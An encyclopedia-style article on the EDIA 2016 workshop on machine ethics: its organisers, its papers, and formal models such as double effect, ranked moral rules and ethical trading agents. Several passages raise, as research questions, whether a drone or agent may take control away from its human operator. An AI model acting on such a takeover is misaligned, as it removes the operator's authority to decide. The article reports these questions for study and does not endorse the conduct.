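# Ethics in the Design of Intelligent Agents (EDIA 2016), a workshop at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence

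## The workshop, its organisers and its proceedings

Ethics in the Design of Intelligent Agents (EDIA 2016) was a one-day workshop on how to build moral reasoning into autonomous programs and robots, and what responsible design of such systems requires. It took place in The Hague on 30 August 2016, alongside the 22nd European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). The proceedings, *Ethics in the Design of Intelligent Agents* (Bonnet, Harbers and colleagues, 2016), contain the workshop's nine papers and are volume 1668 of CEUR Workshop Proceedings, a free online series for computer science workshops.

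An intelligent agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions within set limits. The organisers' examples ranged from search engines and electronic markets to self-driving cars and care robots. Such an agent differs from an ordinary automatic machine in that its actions are harder to predict. *Towards a framework to deal with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2014) contrasts a washing machine, which runs through the same steps in the same order, with a scouting robot, which has to adapt to an unpredictable environment. The robot's makers cannot list beforehand everything it will do. Several agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another form a multi-agent system, which is even harder to predict.

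The workshop drew on two research traditions, machine ethics and value-sensitive design. Machine ethics is research on how machines can take moral considerations into account when making decisions. Value-sensitive design is a method for designers, who identify the human values a technology affects and build for them from the start. They typically work out whom a product affects, ask those people what matters to them, and check technical choices against the answers. A care robot with no moral reasoning can still protect privacy if its makers leave out the camera. The method emerged in the mid-1990s, according to *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, but it was slow to reach AI research. Two years after EDIA, *A Value-Sensitive Design Approach to Intelligent Agents* (Umbrello and De Bellis, 2018) still introduced it to AI safety readers as a novel methodology.

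### Organisers, committee and speakers

Five researchers organised the workshop and edited the proceedings: Grégory Bonnet of the University of Caen Normandy, Maaike Harbers and Koen Hindriks of the Interactive Intelligence Group at Delft University of Technology, Michael Katell of the University of Washington's Information School, and Catherine Tessier of Onera, the French aerospace laboratory. Bonnet had previously worked on reputation systems and on agents that misbehave, and summed up this path as "from malicious agents to ethical agents" in a set of slides on autonomous agents and ethics.

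The programme committee had 24 members. Eight held posts at Dutch universities, one of them jointly with a British university. Four others worked in Britain, four in the United States and three in France, and the remaining five came from Belgium, Portugal, Spain, Italy and Australia. The committee included philosophers of technology, the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor, and computer scientists such as Joanna Bryson of Bath and Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

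Two members of the committee, Bertram Malle and Jeremy Pitt, also gave the invited talks. The proceedings do not record their subjects, but the speakers' other work from those years suggests why the organisers invited them. Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, studies how people judge robots morally. In slides for AFIA (2019), the French association for artificial intelligence, Bonnet used a 2016 study by Malle on whether an agent's shape changes how people judge its decision to sacrifice one person for several. Pitt, of Imperial College London, worked on systems in which people and software govern themselves together, and wrote *Interactive self-governance & value-sensitive design for self-organising socio-technical systems* (2016) with Diaconescu.

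### The two questions and the self-driving car

In the *Preface* to the proceedings, Bonnet, Harbers and colleagues asked what formal organisations, norms, policy models and logical frameworks could control agents' autonomous behaviour in a moral way, and what it means to be a responsible designer of intelligent agents. They argued that as agents gain autonomy, operators and users supervise them less, while the agents meet new situations, deal with agents built on different principles, and act on behalf of people. In their view, regulation and control mechanisms will not remove the ethical difficulty, so designers have to trade values off against each other and plan for moral conflicts.

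Bonnet and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. One might want the car to drive as people do, instead of following the rules of the road to the letter, because other road users could then predict it better. The car's program may then have to balance deontic rule-following (doing what is obligatory and avoiding what is forbidden), the pursuit of the best overall outcome, and an assessment of risk, all of which serve road safety. The example is well chosen because a rule conflicts with its own purpose, so agreeing on the purpose doesn't resolve the conflict. However, it leaves out the law. A car that breaks a traffic rule to be predictable has still broken it, and somebody will have to be held responsible. Bonnet and colleagues raise responsibility only as a general question, about how far society should hold researchers and designers to account. They also ask whether users should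 have the last word on the moral character of their devices, and whether an agent may ever take control away from a human operator.

### Selection and papers

ISPR's *Call* (2016), a copy of the call for papers on a telepresence research society's news site, promised each submission at least three expert reviews. The workshop's site, EDIA (2016), set the submission deadline at 12 June and the decisions at 28 June. Papers that the main conference, ECAI, had rejected could be submitted until 16 June if the conference's reviews were enclosed. Papers that ECAI had accepted in short form could be submitted in their long version by the same date, and the workshop would accept them automatically if the subject fitted.

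The workshop received ten papers and accepted nine, after three or four committee members had reviewed each. Acceptance at that rate is weak evidence of a paper's quality, so readers have to judge each one on its argument. Such a rate is normal for a workshop. In *Call for workshop proposals at ECAI2016*, Dignum (2015) told prospective organisers to expect about 20 participants on average and no fewer than ten, and let them decide whether to publish proceedings. EDIA's proceedings went online on 25 August, five days before the meeting, so they don't include the discussion there.

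EDIA's *Formatting instructions* (2016) limited papers to six pages. One paper, *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, by Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, ran to eight. The closing paper, *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, by Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, kept to the limit. The table follows the order in *EDIA@ECAI 2016* (2016) on dblp, the standard computer science bibliography. The first four papers listed formed the session on ethical issues and applications, and the other five formed the session on ethical models.

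| Authors | Title | Pages | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdiesen, Cligge, Timmermans, Segers, Dignum, van den Hoven | *MOOD: Massive Open Online Deliberation Platform* | 4–9 | An online platform for public deliberation on a large scale |
| Dogan, Chatila, Chauvier, Evans, Hadjixenophontos, Perrin | *Ethics in the Design of Automated Vehicles* | 10–13 | AVEthics, a project on the ethics of automated vehicles |
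| Amrhein, Cyra, Pitsch | *Processes of Reminding and Requesting in Supporting People with Special Needs* | 14–19 | Human ways of reminding as a possible model for a virtual assistant |
| Rolf, Crook | *What If: Robots Create Novel Goals?* | 20–25 | Social value systems as a basis for the ethics of robots that form new goals |
| Mermet, Simon | *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems* | 26–31 | Proof that agents satisfy stated ethical properties |
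| Costa | *Moral Systems of Agent Societies* | 32–37 | Elements for describing and designing the morals of a society of agents |
| Bringsjord, Ghosh, Payne-Joyce | *Deontic Counteridenticals and the Design of Ethically Correct Intelligent Agents* | 38–43 | A logic for duties in sentences of the form "if I were you" |
| Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier | *How Ethical Frameworks Answer to Ethical Dilemmas* | 44–51 | Formal versions of ethical theories, set to work on classic dilemmas |
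| Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier | *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management* | 52–57 | Trading agents with moral rules on a simulated market |

### ETHICAA and a small circle

Four of the nine papers in the table have at least one author who was on the organising or programme committee: Crook, Bringsjord, Tessier, and, on the asset management paper, both Bonnet and Boissier. Bonnet and colleagues do not say how the committee handled submissions from its own members. Dignum, who sent out ECAI's call for workshops, was also an author.

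Three of the five papers in the session on ethical models also came from people connected with ETHICAA (Ethics and Autonomous Agents), a French project funded by the national research agency. The 20 members of its team in 2014 included Mermet, Simon, Tessier, Bonnet and Boissier, and Bonnemains later joined them in writing the project's white paper, *Éthique et agents autonomes* (by Balbo, Berreby and colleagues). Because the people behind these three papers already shared definitions and examples, the session is better read as the output of one research programme, with two outside contributions, than as a survey of the field.

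Belloni and colleagues describe the project's aim as defining what an autonomous entity able to manage ethical conflicts should be. They say such conflicts can arise within one agent whose rules are inconsistent, between an agent and the principles of the system it belongs to, between an agent and its human operator or user, and among several agents. In one of their cases, a drone has to crash after a failure and can reach only two sites, a small village or an outpost where the operator's relatives are. The operator has the authority to choose but also has a personal stake in the choice, so the question is whether the drone may take over.

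Belloni and colleagues reject hard-wiring the right rules into an agent. The law of war requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, but a machine's sensors can hardly do this because so many of the relevant features depend on context. They also hold that no ethical framework is better than the others. They therefore planned to let an agent combine several frameworks, detect where these disagree, and explain its decision to a person. A convinced utilitarian or Kantian would deny that all frameworks are equally good. Treating them as equal is easier to defend as an engineering decision, since the designers of a system for many users cannot wait for moral philosophers to agree.

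By May 2015 the team had a long roadmap, *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015). It sets out the vocabulary of agents and organisations in detail and includes a caution from psychoanalysis, unusual in a computer science report, that if an artificial agent tells a story, a human being wrote it.

### Earlier, parallel and later meetings

By 2016, machine ethics was more than ten years old as an organised field. It got its name and held its first meeting at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in autumn 2005. The neighbouring field of robot ethics had held its first workshop in 2002. Malle counted 41 academic publications on robot ethics up to 2004, 88 from 2005 to 2009, and 179 from 2010 to December 2014.

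EDIA had a forerunner in the European multi-agent community, a workshop on the rights and duties of autonomous agents at ECAI 2012 in Montpellier. In *Functional Rights and Duties at the Micro and Macro Social Levels*, Costa (2012) argued there that a duty is more than an obligation, because an obligation concerns one agent's behaviour while a duty always corresponds to someone else's right. Costa's example was a shop whose internal norm obliges employees to leave value-added tax off the prices in the window, while consumer regulation gives customers a right to see the full amount and the shop a duty to show it. Costa contributed a paper on the morals of whole agent societies to EDIA in 2016.

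AAAI held a workshop on AI and ethics in January 2015, and similar meetings followed in quick succession in 2016. A seminar on engineering moral agents met in June at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. One of its talks, which appears in Lingnan University's *Dagstuhl Seminar 16222* (2016), dealt with the political and democratic control of machines with ethics built in. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence hosted a workshop on 9 July, with additional funding from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. The programme in University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) has a different mix of topics from EDIA's. Two of its eleven talks had the singularity or superintelligence in the title, and Nate Soares spoke on value learning, the problem of getting a machine to learn what people want. EDIA's call and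 preface mention neither superintelligence nor existential risk. They address the risk that agents already in use, or nearly so, could make "irrelevant, counter-productive, or even dangerous decisions".

The workshop's subject matched the general theme of ECAI 2016, "AI for human values". ECAI (2016) announced a public session on AI and human values for 1 September at the Peace Palace, the seat of the International Court of Justice. Bryson and Peter Asaro, both on EDIA's committee, also served on the committee of *Machine Ethics and Machine Law* (2016), Jagiellonian University's November conference in Cracow.

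EDIA's proceedings call it the "1st Workshop", but later meetings on its theme had other names. A thematic day at PRIMA 2017, a conference on multi-agent systems, centred on the question "Can we, and should we, build ethically-aware agents?", and *Ethics by Design* gives its first conclusions. Asking whether such agents should be built went further than EDIA's call, which assumed that they were worth building. A later Dagstuhl seminar, with 35 participants, widened the subject from ethics to include trust and verification methods. The theme returned to ECAI in 2023 with VALE, a workshop on value engineering in AI.

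### Morals and ethics

Several EDIA papers rely on a distinction between morals and ethics that is absent from everyday English and that many philosophers ignore. It comes partly from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who in *Oneself as Another* (1990) used "ethics" for the aim of a good life, with and for others, in just institutions, and "morality" for the norms that bind people as they pursue it. When norms conflict, he argued, people have to return to that aim. Bonnemains and colleagues adopt a shorter version, in which norms define what is compulsory or prohibited and ethics also involves judging what is fair for oneself and others.

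Cointe and colleagues distinguish morals from ethics. For them, morals consist of moral rules, each of which marks an action in a given context as good or bad according to the values and customs of a person or group. Unlike laws, these rules are not enforced by officials or explicit penalties. Together with moral values such as transparency, they form a theory of the good. People still accept many acts that fall short of their own rules, because they also have needs and desires and cannot do everything. Ethics is how they reconcile their morals, desires and abilities, using ethical principles that form a theory of the right. For example, an investor may hold the moral rule that trading in the defence sector is bad. When every profitable trade breaks some rule, the paper's sample principle is to take the most profitable action that breaks as few rules as possible.

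An act can therefore be immoral and still right. Bonnet's slides for AFIA include the principle that it is right to do something immoral when necessity forces it. The division is useful to programmers, who can replace an investor's moral rules with, say, those of Islamic finance without changing the decision procedure. But it keeps little of Ricoeur's idea of ethics as an aim. Ethics has become a rule for choosing among options, and a principle that puts profit first is hard to recognise as a view of the good life.

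The papers also differ in their terminology. Bonnemains and colleagues treat "Thou shalt not lie" as a principle or moral value, whereas Cointe and colleagues would classify it as a moral rule. The doctrine of double effect is an ethical principle in the asset management paper and an ethical framework in the one on dilemmas. This doctrine can permit an act with a bad side effect if the act is not itself wrong, the harm is neither the end nor the means, and the harm is proportionate.

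## Formal models of moral judgement, tested on worked examples

Three of the workshop's papers, which deal with ethical theories, ranked moral rules, and the morals of whole agent societies, support their claims with definitions and derivations. Anyone can check these papers easily by redoing the derivations. It is harder to tell how much of a moral verdict comes from the formalism and how much its designers put in at the start.

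### Ethical theories as functions

Bonnemains and colleagues want a robot to be able to explain to its operator why a decision is ethically acceptable or not, so they need ethical theories precise enough to compute with. Their test cases are two trolley problems, a family of thought experiments begun by the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track. In the switch case, the agent can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the agent can push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path, stopping the trolley but killing him.

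The model describes the world as a list of facts. Each fact has two opposed values, such as "five people are alive" and "five people are dead". The agent makes a decision, which may be to do nothing, and the decision leads to an event that changes some of the facts. The new list of facts is the effect. In the switch case, the decision is to move the switch, the event is the trolley hitting one person, and the effect is that one person is dead and five are alive. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the agent knows every possible decision and all its effects, and that all human lives count equally.

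Each ethical framework then becomes a function that takes a decision and a starting state and returns one of three verdicts: acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined.

The consequentialist function sorts the facts in an effect into positive and negative. One decision beats another only if both its positive facts and its negative facts are preferable to the other's. The winner is then acceptable and the loser unacceptable. If neither decision beats the other, both are undetermined. With more than two options, a decision must beat all the others to be acceptable.

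The result of the deontological function depends only on the nature of the decision, not on its effects. That nature may be good, neutral, bad or undetermined. A good or neutral decision is acceptable, and a bad one is unacceptable. If the decision's nature is undetermined, its acceptability is also undetermined.

The third function turns the conditions of double effect into three rules. The decision must be good or neutral, no negative fact may be a means to a positive one, and the negative facts must be proportional to the positive ones. One fact counts as a means to another if it leads to the other in every possible future.

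A single harm is proportional to a single benefit if it is less important than the benefit or about as important. Most decisions have several effects, so Bonnemains and colleagues offer two ways of comparing sets of harms and benefits. The "democratic" test requires every harm to be proportional to at least one benefit. The "elitist" test requires every benefit to have at least one harm proportional to it.

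They illustrate the difference with Sam, who wants a candy. If Sam steals it, he will feel guilty and be punished. Theft fails the democratic test because he finds the punishment disproportionate to having a candy and nothing good balances it. It passes the elitist test because he finds the guilt proportional. Buying the candy passes both tests because Sam loses his money but gets the candy and a free lollipop. Killing the seller fails both because going to jail and never having candy again are each disproportionate to one candy.

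Oddly, adding a harm can make a decision easier to justify under the elitist test. Suppose that, in the last case, Sam would also feel a little guilty about the killing, and that he finds this guilt proportional to the candy. The murder now passes the test, because one small harm is enough to match the only benefit. The democratic test is therefore much safer.

### The two trolley cases

In the switch case, consequentialism favours moving the switch, because saving five people is better than saving one, and one death is better than five. Bonnemains and colleagues classify moving the switch and doing nothing as neutral, so deontology accepts both. The doctrine of double effect accepts only moving the switch. Neither decision uses a death as a means, but one death is proportional to saving five lives, while five deaths are not proportional to saving one.

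| Switch case | Consequentialism | Deontology | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the switch | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Do nothing | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

In the footbridge case, the number of lives at stake and the consequentialist verdicts are unchanged. Pushing the man counts as a bad decision, so it is unacceptable under deontology. It also breaks two of the three rules of double effect, because it is bad in itself and the man's death is the means of saving the five.

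| Footbridge case | Consequentialism | Deontology | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Do nothing | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

In the double-effect column, no decision is permitted. People usually apply the doctrine to an act with a harmful side effect, and they can refrain if the act is impermissible. This model treats doing nothing as a decision, so its bad effects must also pass the proportionality rule. Inaction fails because five deaths are out of proportion to the heavy man's survival. A robot that followed this function alone would need another rule to choose between the decisions.

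Bonnemains and colleagues measure the similarity of two frameworks as the share of decisions on which their verdicts agree. Over the four decisions in the tables, consequentialism and deontology agree on one, consequentialism and double effect on three, and deontology and double effect on two. Their chart adds a third dilemma, and they conclude that double effect is close to both of the other frameworks. That result depends heavily on how the model treats inaction. If doing nothing were exempt from the proportionality rule, double effect would agree with deontology on all four decisions and with consequentialism on only one.

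The designers make many of the moral judgements before the functions run. The deontological verdicts simply repeat the labels "neutral" and "bad" that the designers gave to the decisions. Bonnemains and colleagues admit that such labels are hard to assign and depend on context, since denouncing a criminal is different from denouncing someone in 1945. They do not explain where the orders of preference and proportionality come from. They treat all effects as certain, and they acknowledge that somebody has to choose which facts to include. Since every framework handles some cases badly, they keep to the ETHICAA plan of combining several, and suggest voting as one possible method.

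Later work has tried to reduce how much morality designers have to supply. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents a logic based on Kant's formula of universal law, in which a program derives norms for concrete situations from general axioms. The logic evaluates an action together with its purpose, whereas the 2016 model looks up a label for the action alone.

### Double effect after the workshop

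In *Embedded ethics* (2018), a longer version of the paper, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier applied the model to a military drone whose task is to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before the drone can do so, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can either put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed, or carry on and destroy the launcher.

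If lives and goods are not comparable, consequentialism gives no verdict. If lives come first, it favours saving the civilians. Deontology accepts both decisions, because the article labels both as good. Double effect forbids the drone to save the civilians, since its own destruction would be the means of saving them. Whether it may carry on depends on which test of proportionality is used. The article assumes that harm to the civilians is proportional to keeping the factory safe but not to keeping the drone intact. Carrying on therefore passes the democratic test but fails the elitist one, which again leaves the drone with no permitted decision. Bonnemains and colleagues concede that one would expect a machine to sacrifice itself when human life is at stake. They value the formalism for showing exactly where subjective choices enter.

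The model also omits intention, which is central to the doctrine. Bonnemains and colleagues simply assume that the agent never wishes for harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, used a richer logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes and intends. In their version an action complies with the doctrine if it satisfies four conditions:

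- Nothing forbids the action.
- Its net benefit exceeds a set threshold.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

To test whether a harm is a means to a benefit, they remove the people and things involved in the harm from the description and check whether the benefit still follows. The trolley still turns away from the others if nobody is on the side track, but nothing stops it if the man from the bridge is absent. They ran both cases with two people on the main track, a value of −1 for each death and a threshold of 0.5. Their theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, found that switching complies with the doctrine and pushing does not. Pushing failed only because it uses the man's death as a means. This is more informative than the 2016 result, in which the label "bad" had already ruled out pushing.

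The drawback is that a verifier needs access to the agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the car without that intention complies, although both behave identically. This method therefore cannot verify a system that reveals only its actions, and asking the system about its intentions means relying on its honesty. Their logic also cannot handle uncertainty, and they left out a further condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all.

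The doctrine of double effect can easily go wrong in code, as Dennis and Fisher (2024) show in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* with the example of a smart home. If a fire broke out in the dark, the house was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate the residents. The developers had assigned −1 to the lights being on, because they use electricity, and +10 to people's safety. Since the residents needed light to see their way out, a negative effect was a means to a positive one. The doctrine made this plan impermissible, so the house did not evacuate them. The developers could not agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later consequence of the lights being on, which takes it out of the causal chain that leads to safety.

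The smart home and the drone fail for the same reason. The doctrine forbids using harm as a means, and it gets its appeal from cases where a person is harmed. Both programs extend the ban to anything with a negative value, including an electricity bill and a wrecked machine. The ban applies however large the benefit is.

Some recent work states the doctrine in ordinary language instead. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological" AI agent, in which one article calls intended harm impermissible and foreseen harm "potentially permissible". This wording avoids crude numbers but is too vague to give a verdict on foreseen harm.

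### Ranked rules as provable properties

Mermet and Simon (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, ask whether an agent's program follows a given ranking of moral rules. A moral rule here limits the values a variable may take in a particular context. An ethical rule ranks the moral rules, and the ranking may change with the circumstances.

Their opening example is a self-driving car. A rule of caution says that on ice the speed must be at most 30 km/h. A rule of respect for other drivers says that on a motorway it must be at least 80 km/h. On an icy motorway no speed satisfies both, so no program could provably obey the two rules as they stand. Mermet and Simon therefore translate the rules and their ranking into invariants, which are conditions that must hold at every moment while the program runs. If caution ranks above respect, the translation gives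 three of them:

- If there is ice, the speed is at most 30.
- If there is no ice and the car is on a motorway, the speed is at least 80.
- If there is ice and the car is on a motorway, the speed satisfies both rules, provided that such a speed exists.

No such speed exists, so the last condition imposes no requirement and the car must keep to 30 or less. The three invariants are consistent, even though the two moral rules contradicted each other.

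The same translation works for a traffic light at a crossroads. One rule requires the light to be orange or red whenever the light on the other road is green or orange. Another requires it to be green at all times, because it stands on a priority road. With safety ranked first, the light must be green except when the first rule requires orange or red.

A third example concerns lying. Agent C turns down a meeting date that A has proposed and has to give one of four reasons: C is seeing A's wife that day, C is ill, A is bad at organising meetings, or C has had an accident in a car that B lent. Hearing the first or third reason would hurt A, and hearing about the accident would hurt B. C ranks not hurting people above telling the truth. The invariants therefore require C to tell A the truth if C is ill or has had the accident. Otherwise, C must falsely give one of those two reasons. The rules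 treat each listener separately, so if C is seeing A's wife, C must deceive A but tell B the truth, and nothing in the model stops B from passing it on.

The motorway example also shows a weakness in the translation. When two rules conflict, the translation drops the lower-ranked one completely, even where the agent could come closer to satisfying it. A car standing still on an icy motorway therefore satisfies the invariants as well as one driving at 30 km/h. Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017), in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, a longer French version of the work, suggest reversing the ranking when the car is on its way to an emergency department. A car doing 130 km/h on ice would then satisfy the invariants as well as one doing 80 km/h.

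Mermet and Simon prove the invariants with their own method, GDT4MAS, which describes an agent's behaviour as a tree of goals and subgoals and generates the statements to be proved. A theorem prover then searches for the proofs. If it finds them, the agent as specified follows the ethical rule. If it does not, the agent may or may not follow the rule, because the statements are written in first-order logic, which is only semi-decidable. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if a statement follows from the specification, but it may go on for ever if the statement does not. While the search is still running, one cannot tell whether the agent breaks the rule or the prover needs more time. Showing a violation would require a separate proof or a run of the program in which the violation occurs.

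Mermet and Simon work out the translation for two moral rules at a time and for limits on single variables, so they cannot yet express, for example, a rule that ties the maximum speed to the sharpness of a bend. They also wanted to add moral values. Bonnet and colleagues did so in 2017 by basing the ranking of rules on a ranking of values such as caution and respect, though they take the ranking of values as given.

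In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains and colleagues object that this approach presupposes a norm for every situation and that ranking norms cannot solve a dilemma. The second objection is too strong, because a ranking always produces a decision, although whether the ranking is right remains open. For example, *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017), a technical report from the ETHICAA project, expresses the switch case as two ranked rules. The utilitarian rule is to switch if more people are on the trolley's present track than on the other one, and the deontological rule is not to switch if anyone is on the other track. If the utilitarian rule ranks higher, the agent switches to save five people but does nothing if the numbers are equal.

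The deontological rule in this example forbids switching, whereas Bonnemains and colleagues call switching neutral. Researchers on one project thus encoded the same theory in opposite ways for the best-known case in the field. The report contains both views. In a later section, Boissier and colleagues model the trolley cases with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as events occur, and treat values as resources that a decision can use up. In their model, switching respects "Thou shalt not kill" if one considers only the action, but violates it if one counts all the consequences.

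### Which properties to verify

If ethicists disagree about the right answer to a dilemma, it is not obvious what a proof about an ethical machine should establish. Dennis and Fisher reject the idea that a program can be treated as correct once the people affected have approved the machine's values. They think many people would have approved the causal rules and values in their smart home example, which looked harmless, without noticing that the house would not evacuate its occupants.

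They propose verifying that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, and that its rules give the right result in scenarios where people do agree. An earlier project ran the first kind of check on a robot that guarded a person from danger under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require it to protect people first, then obey orders, then protect itself. A model checker, which works through every possible state of a system, confirmed that the robot put itself at risk only when every alternative broke a higher law. An example of the second kind is checking that an uncrewed aircraft in an emergency lands on a public road only if no empty field is available. Given the impasse on the footbridge, it also seems useful to check that at least one decision always remains permissible.

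Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, still use ranked rules and propose building them into the development of AI systems from the start. Their program compares actions one priority level at a time, starting with the highest, and chooses the action with fewer violations at the first level where the numbers differ. If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100) and lying violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program chooses the lie but still records it as a violation. Because it chooses the least bad action, it avoids the impasse of double effect, and it reports a tie when two actions rank equally under the rules. Drechsler and Plump stress that any guarantee holds only relative to the chosen rules and the model of the world. For example, if the system wrongly classifies a manipulative message as harmless, its decision can be wrong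 even though its reasoning is formally correct.

Other recent work relaxes the demand for strict rules or for proof. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) checks models of risky ethical decisions using Petri nets with fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth. It also reviews an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if its choices match an ethicist's often enough. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) uses a simulated search-and-rescue world, where agents with a built-in ban on entering hazardous areas never entered them and a utilitarian agent entered them most often. An agent with the ban also completed its assigned rescues more often than an amoral one (0.813 against 0.726), but only because crossing a hazard slowed agents down in that version of the test. Unlike a proof, which covers every situation the specification allows, these results cover only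 the situations simulated.

### Praise, blame and prejudice among agents

The models so far are for judging one agent's decisions. Costa, in *Moral Systems of Agent Societies* (2016), sets out what a society of agents needs to have morals. Costa bases this on the jurist Hans Kelsen's theory of law, which describes how any legal system is built and operates, whatever its laws say. Costa likewise leaves the content of the moral norms open.

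A moral system in this sense contains four kinds of statement. Moral norms prohibit, require or permit a type of conduct for a class of agents. Moral facts record who did what and when. Moral judgements attach praise or blame to such facts. Judgement rules say when an agent may praise or blame another. Suppose a norm prohibits delivery robots from blocking doorways, and one blocks a doorway at noon. A judgement rule then allows other agents to blame it. Judging is itself conduct, so others may blame an agent for blaming unfairly.

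Each agent keeps its own "moral model" of the others, which holds the norms, rules, facts and judgements it believes apply to them. Agents learn about each other gradually, so these models are incomplete and may conflict. Costa calls a conflict an "objective moral contradiction" when the agents involved present their own points of view as the objective truth. Such contradictions matter most when an agent society mediates between human groups with different morals. Costa calls giving agents the means to handle these conflicts "moral design".

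Costa also argues that every moral judgement is in principle prejudiced, because an incomplete model of an individual fits many similar individuals equally well, so the judge is judging a class. The definitions do not support so broad a claim. Under Costa's own judgement rules, blame depends on what the agent did and the norm it broke, and the doorway example can be judged without a stereotype of delivery robots. A later passage gives a narrower and more convincing account, in which prejudice means replacing what an individual did with what its group supposedly does.

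The paper has no worked example and does not formally define compliance with a norm, although all praise and blame depend on it. Mermet and Simon's invariants could supply a definition for norms that depend only on the values of a few variables, such as those on speed and traffic lights.

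## Software demonstrations with simulated agents

Two of the workshop's papers present software simulations of agents as well as definitions and proofs. In one, ethical traders operate on a simulated stock market, and in the other, a simulated carer decides whether to give a dying patient a lethal dose. These simulations show that a machine can carry out the definitions, and they can also expose consequences the designers did not intend.

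### A trader with moral rules

Cointe and colleagues built their traders as belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent turns what it perceives into beliefs, works out which actions are possible and which would serve its desires, and commits to one of them as its intention. Cointe and colleagues added two processes that run before the agent commits.

The "goodness" process identifies moral actions. It starts from statements that link an action in a given situation to a value, for example that buying a very volatile asset goes against carefulness. Moral rules then rate actions or values. One such rule is that acting for the environment is moral. An action can count as moral even if the agent cannot perform it or has no desire to.

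The "rightness" process takes the possible, desired and moral actions and applies ethical principles to them in an order of preference. The ethical traders had three principles, from most to least preferred:

1. It is right to do something possible, desirable and moral that is not also immoral.
2. It is right to do something possible and desirable that is not immoral.
3. It is right to do something possible and moral that is neither immoral nor undesirable.

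The agent uses a lower principle only if no action satisfies a higher one. It therefore prefers a moral trade to a neutral one if it desires both, but it will choose a neutral trade it desires over a moral one it is indifferent to.

The simulation ran on a laptop, which limited the number of agents. For each asset, ten traders placed random orders to imitate the noise of a real market. Eight other traders pursued only profit. They bought a share if its average price over the last 20 minutes was above its average over the last 40, and sold it otherwise. If the price moved more than two standard deviations away from the shorter average, they did the reverse. Two ethical traders used the same strategy to decide which trades were desirable and then applied the two moral processes. Each agent started with a random portfolio worth about 500 euros.

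The ethical traders believed that EDF, the French national energy producer, produced nuclear power. In their list of values, trading in nuclear producers helped to fight climate change but went against the promotion of renewable energy, so trading EDF shares was both moral and immoral. All three principles exclude anything immoral, even if it is also moral, and the number of EDF shares in the portfolio that Cointe and colleagues present never changed.

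The veto also meant that the trader kept the nuclear shares it started with, though an investor who objects to nuclear power would probably want to sell them. The paper's sample code would allow the sale, because it marks only the buying of nuclear shares as contrary to renewable energy. But the text describes a ban on trading them, which the program apparently enforced, since the trader's holding stayed constant.

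The ethical trader mostly traded shares in Legrand, a French maker of electrical equipment. Legrand had a label from the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies responsible forestry, and the value attached to this label was environmental reporting. Trading Legrand shares was the only action that counted as moral without also being immoral. Selling them was as moral as buying them, so the agent could satisfy its preferred principle by repeatedly buying and selling the same shares, which is an odd way to support environmental reporting.

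Cointe and colleagues did not measure what ethical trading costs or how a population of ethical traders affects a market, and they list both as open questions. A rough comparison of returns would have been possible, since the eight profit-seeking traders used the same strategy on the same market, but the random portfolios would have required many runs. Cointe and colleagues also write that moral rules can equally cover how to trade, for example by forbidding market manipulation, but their experiment tested only rules about what to trade.

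### Duties borrowed from a colleague

In *Deontic Counteridenticals and the Design of Ethically Correct Intelligent Agents*, Bringsjord, Ghosh and Payne-Joyce (2016) wanted a faster way to control agents than their laboratory's existing method, which relied on deontic logic, the formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. In that method, engineers choose an ethical theory, write its principles as formulas, and have a theorem prover work out what the agent must or must not do. The laboratory's automated doctrine of double effect, published a year later, belongs to this line of work. The researchers expected the method to succeed eventually but called it laborious, and hoped agents could learn their duties more quickly from well-behaved colleagues.

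The proposed shortcut uses deontic counteridenticals. A counteridentical is a conditional that supposes one individual to be another, as in "if I were you", and it is deontic if it concerns duties. A robot that sees a colleague praised for refraining from an action could reason that it would be obliged to refrain if it were that colleague, and so refrain itself. Bringsjord and colleagues call a counteridentical "deep" if it really puts one individual in the other's place, and "shallow" if it only changes a property, as in "if the defendant had driven with ordinary care".

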